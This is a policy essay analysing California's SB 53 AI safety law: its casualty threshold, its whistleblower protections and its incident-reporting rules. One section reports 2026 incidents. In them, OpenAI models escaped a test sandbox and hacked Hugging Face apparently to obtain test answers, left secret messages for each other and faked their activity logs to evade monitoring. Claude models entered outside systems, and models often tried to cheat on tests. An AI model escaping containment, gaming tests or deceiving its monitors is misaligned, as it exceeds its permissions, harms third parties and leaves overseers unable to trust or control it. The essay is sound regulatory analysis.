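In 2025 a California State Assembly paper contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of automated decisions with frontier risks that were "for the moment, speculative and remote" but possibly catastrophic. The escapes from testing environments that the governor cited a year later make those frontier risks look less speculative and remote. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who called SB 53 "modest but reasonable", told Global News Insight that people could already use AI for large-scale cyber and biological attacks.

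Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, gave a more modest reason in San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. He said that some harms are already emerging and others are less certain, so the state needs "evidence-generating policy" to show where to regulate next. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that published safety policies could also help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care.

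These arguments justify having rules in advance for disasters, but they don't justify having no such rules for other harms, because a court can't reverse a teenager's death any more than it can reverse a pandemic. Woodside's reason arguably supports the critics, since companies can already gather evidence about long chatbot conversations from millions of users, while evidence about mass-casualty attacks will hopefully always be scarce.

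## Does the bar keep warnings from reaching the state?

Most of what California learns about dangerous AI models under SB 53 comes from documents that companies write about themselves. The law relies on employees' warnings to the authorities and companies' mandatory reports of certain incidents to bring problems to light. The harm bar limits both, though critics often describe those limits incorrectly.

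### The case against the bar for whistleblowers

California's general whistleblower law, as LawAI explains, bars employers from punishing any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but it doesn't protect one who warns of a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 partly fills that gap for covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company of a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". But the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, so the harm bar applies.

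Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, thinks the bar will silence whistleblowers. In *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), she called the standard "too high", arbitrary and difficult to prove, and predicted that companies would fight over every qualifying phrase in court. LawAI also expects a chilling effect, because AI risks are new and uncertain and an employee can rarely say how much harm a risk would cause.

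LawAI adds that a risk of 49 deaths seems not to be bad enough to raise with the government. This example is weaker than it looks because the bar also counts serious injuries, and an attack that killed 49 people would almost certainly cause the two serious injuries needed to pass it. A danger likely to kill 5 people and seriously injure 20 is a better example, since it falls below the bar. LawAI makes a stronger point about the single-incident rule. A model might threaten hundreds of lives through separate channels at different times, and an employee who foresaw this might have no catastrophic risk to report.

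Other whistleblower laws and bills set no such bar. According to LawAI, New York's existing whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley proposed in Congress in May 2025, would protect good-faith reports of AI security vulnerabilities or violations, including reports by contractors, with no minimum harm. Luskin also cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 federal financial reform law, which has no monetary threshold for protection against retaliation. But Dodd-Frank protects people who report possible breaches of securities law, and the closest equivalent in California, protection for reporting a breach of SB 53, has no threshold either.

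### What an employee has to believe

To be protected, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists. This is an easier test than the one Luskin describes, in which whistleblowers would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material. LawAI considers the "reasonable cause" standard friendly to whistleblowers and consistent with existing California law. A safety researcher who reasonably feared an attack with 60 victims would keep the protection even if the true figure turned out to be 30. But the researcher must decide whether to speak before any court has said what counts as reasonable.

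Any employee, covered or not, can also report a breach of SB 53. Breaches include a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, a missing transparency report, an incident the company failed to report, or a failure to follow the company's own frontier AI framework. Reporting any of these doesn't require the employee to estimate casualties. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its framework required for high cybersecurity risk. An OpenAI employee with reasonable cause to believe the same thing could have reported it to the state. But this route depends on what the company has promised, and employees have little to report if the framework is vague.

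The table shows how the rules seem to apply to some hypothetical warnings. In each case, the employee has reasonable cause for concern, and the company has broken no law unless noted.

| Who warns, and about what | Protected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher, about a model that could help someone injure hundreds with a nerve agent | Yes | Covered employee and catastrophic risk |
| The same researcher, about an attack likely to injure 20 people | Probably not | Below the harm bar |
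| The same researcher, about a chatbot that encourages suicidal users | Probably not | No listed conduct |
| A salesperson, about a breach of the company's published framework | Yes | Breach of SB 53 |
| A salesperson, about a model that could help someone injure hundreds with a nerve agent | Probably not | Not a covered employee |
| A contractor who tests models, about any of these | Probably not | Not an employee |

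The casualty threshold alone excludes only the warning about 20 people. The limits on who is protected may matter more, since AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. As Luskin acknowledges, California courts allow some claims for wrongful dismissal that violates public policy, so an employee these statutes don't cover may still have recourse.

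Neither Luskin nor LawAI identifies anyone who kept quiet because of the harm bar, so the chilling effect remains a prediction. It is still plausible, since people who keep quiet rarely leave evidence. But SB 53 didn't take away an older right to warn about smaller dangers, because the general law didn't protect employees who warned of a danger that broke no law, however many people it threatened.

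### Which incidents must a company report?

Developers must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The enacted text in AGORA covers four kinds of incident:

- **Compromised weights:** someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
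- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

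Developers must report compromised weights or loss of control if even one person is injured, however slightly. Deception is reportable without any injury, although its definition relies on the term "catastrophic risk", which includes the harm bar. So the claim that California requires reports only of disasters with more than 50 victims is wrong.

The rules still work badly as an early warning. If a foreign government stole the weights of a leading model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to someone's injury or death, which might take months or never happen. Most people would want the state to know before then. The 24-hour rule has the same weakness. It applies only to critical safety incidents, so, except in cases of deception, harm must normally have occurred before the developer has a duty to warn of more harm. In July 2025 the California State Assembly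 described the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events", but the enacted version mostly tracks events that have already hurt someone.

Descriptions of these rules are often unreliable. Luskin and LawAI both quote a definition that counts compromised weights even if they lead only to property damage. The section on company reports doesn't contain that wording. They were probably quoting the Labor Code's separate definitions, which refer to "foundation models", as their quotations do. If so, property damage helps determine which employees are covered, but it doesn't make a theft of the weights reportable. Luskin also leaves out deception, the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone suffers harm.

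### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. They carried out about 17,600 hacking actions in four days, according to a Politico article quoted in the California Assembly's background paper for a hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

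Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems through a misconfigured test environment. It had disclosed a fourth by September. Meta also reported unauthorised access by its models.

OES decided that the OpenAI case fell outside the reporting rules. OES official Jonathan Snow said at the August 10 hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later told the site that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

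Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a LawAI commentary, had already compared the hack with the definition. Nobody had died or been injured, and the known financial damage was limited, so they ruled out every kind of incident except deception. They also doubted that the hack met all the conditions for deception. In July the public didn't know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing, and an intrusion with limited damage seemed far from a billion-dollar disaster.

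Later evidence strengthens the case for deception. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks like a way to defeat monitoring. The law excludes only tests designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

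The remaining question is whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The harm bar matters most here, because someone has to judge whether models that broke into one company might, in another incident, have done more than $1 billion in damage or hurt more than 50 people. OpenAI could reasonably have said no, but a regulator could reasonably have disagreed, since the models had evaded control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, both of which are listed conduct. Snow gave his answer before the METR and Redwood report appeared, and the case looks more evenly balanced now than it did then.

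Anthropic's cases look easier to classify. In its September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Without deception or a known injury, Anthropic probably didn't have to report the incidents, even if the models exceeded the compute threshold. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic and Meta cases, or an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

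An OpenAI employee who wanted to warn the state about such a hack would have faced the same uncertainty. A covered employee could argue that the next target might be a hospital network or a bank. Anyone else would need reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law by not reporting. The unclear definition might have helped that person in July, but it is harder to argue that the company broke the law now that OES has publicly said the hack didn't qualify.

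### What has reached the state so far?

No incident report to OES about any of these break-ins is publicly known, but SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, so some may have been filed. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face hack, according to KQED. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

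The regular summaries of internal-use risk, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* also describes, might alert the agency to dangerous models. But they cover a company's risk assessments and need not include accidents during testing.

From January 1, 2027, OES must produce a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must produce one on warnings from covered employees. Both will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. OES doesn't appear to have published any incident figures yet. A low incident count in January would be hard to interpret because, by OES's reading, the year's best-known AI break-in didn't qualify as a critical safety incident. The Attorney General's report may be more useful for testing the whistleblower critique, although it can't include people who decided not to come forward.

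### Ways to let more warnings through

Lowering the bar would help employees more than it would improve incident reporting. If the bar fell to one death or serious injury, a researcher would no longer have to guess whether an attack would hurt 20 people or 60. The Attorney General would probably receive more weak warnings, but the requirements of reasonable cause and a "specific and substantial" danger would still filter out many of them. A lower casualty figure wouldn't have made the Hugging Face hack reportable, since it injured nobody. A much lower dollar figure might have made it reportable, but the developer would have had to estimate another company's losses within 15 days.

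Removing the single-incident rule would protect warnings about harm that builds up slowly. But a widely used model might then meet the bar by contributing to more than 50 serious injuries over several years, without being unusually dangerous at any one time. The July 2025 wording, which also counted a "scheme" or "course of conduct", would be a reasonable compromise, though employees and companies would still have to decide which harms belonged together.

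Near-miss reporting would do the most to address the events of 2026. Arnold and Llerena would make model theft and loss of control reportable even without harm, along with unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or safety failures. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that the company also wanted to amend SB 53 to expand the law's safeguards. OpenAI's proposal would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That closely fits the Hugging Face hack, but it would not cover theft of OpenAI's own model weights.

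Too many reports could make the useful ones hard to find. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and OES would learn little from a separate notice about every attempt. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic, aggregated reports for less urgent events and a short initial notice when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. They would also let an agency refine the categories by regulation, which could reduce some of the uncertainty about what counts, although companies would have to keep up with changing rules.

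State officials now accept that the state collects too little information under the current rules. The California Governor's November proposals would expand incident reporting, but the Legislature would still have to decide which near misses count. Ziosi and colleagues also write that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they list how to sort incident information among the choices the state faces.

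Protecting every good-faith safety warning, as Luskin favours, would remove the need to estimate casualties. Good faith requires only that the employee honestly believes the warning, while reasonable cause also requires sensible grounds for it. SB 53 already uses the looser standard for the anonymous internal channel that large frontier developers must provide. LawAI point out that an employee could use that channel properly, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53 for retaliation because they lacked reasonable cause. A good-faith standard throughout would fix this, but it would also protect some honest but baseless accusations.

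A smaller amendment could keep the reasonable-cause standard but drop the requirement that the danger result from a catastrophic risk. The researcher in the table could then warn about an attack with 20 victims, and probably about the chatbot as well. The salesperson and the contractor would still need a wider definition of who is covered. Even with these changes, LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law, so the state might receive a well-founded warning and be unable to act on it.
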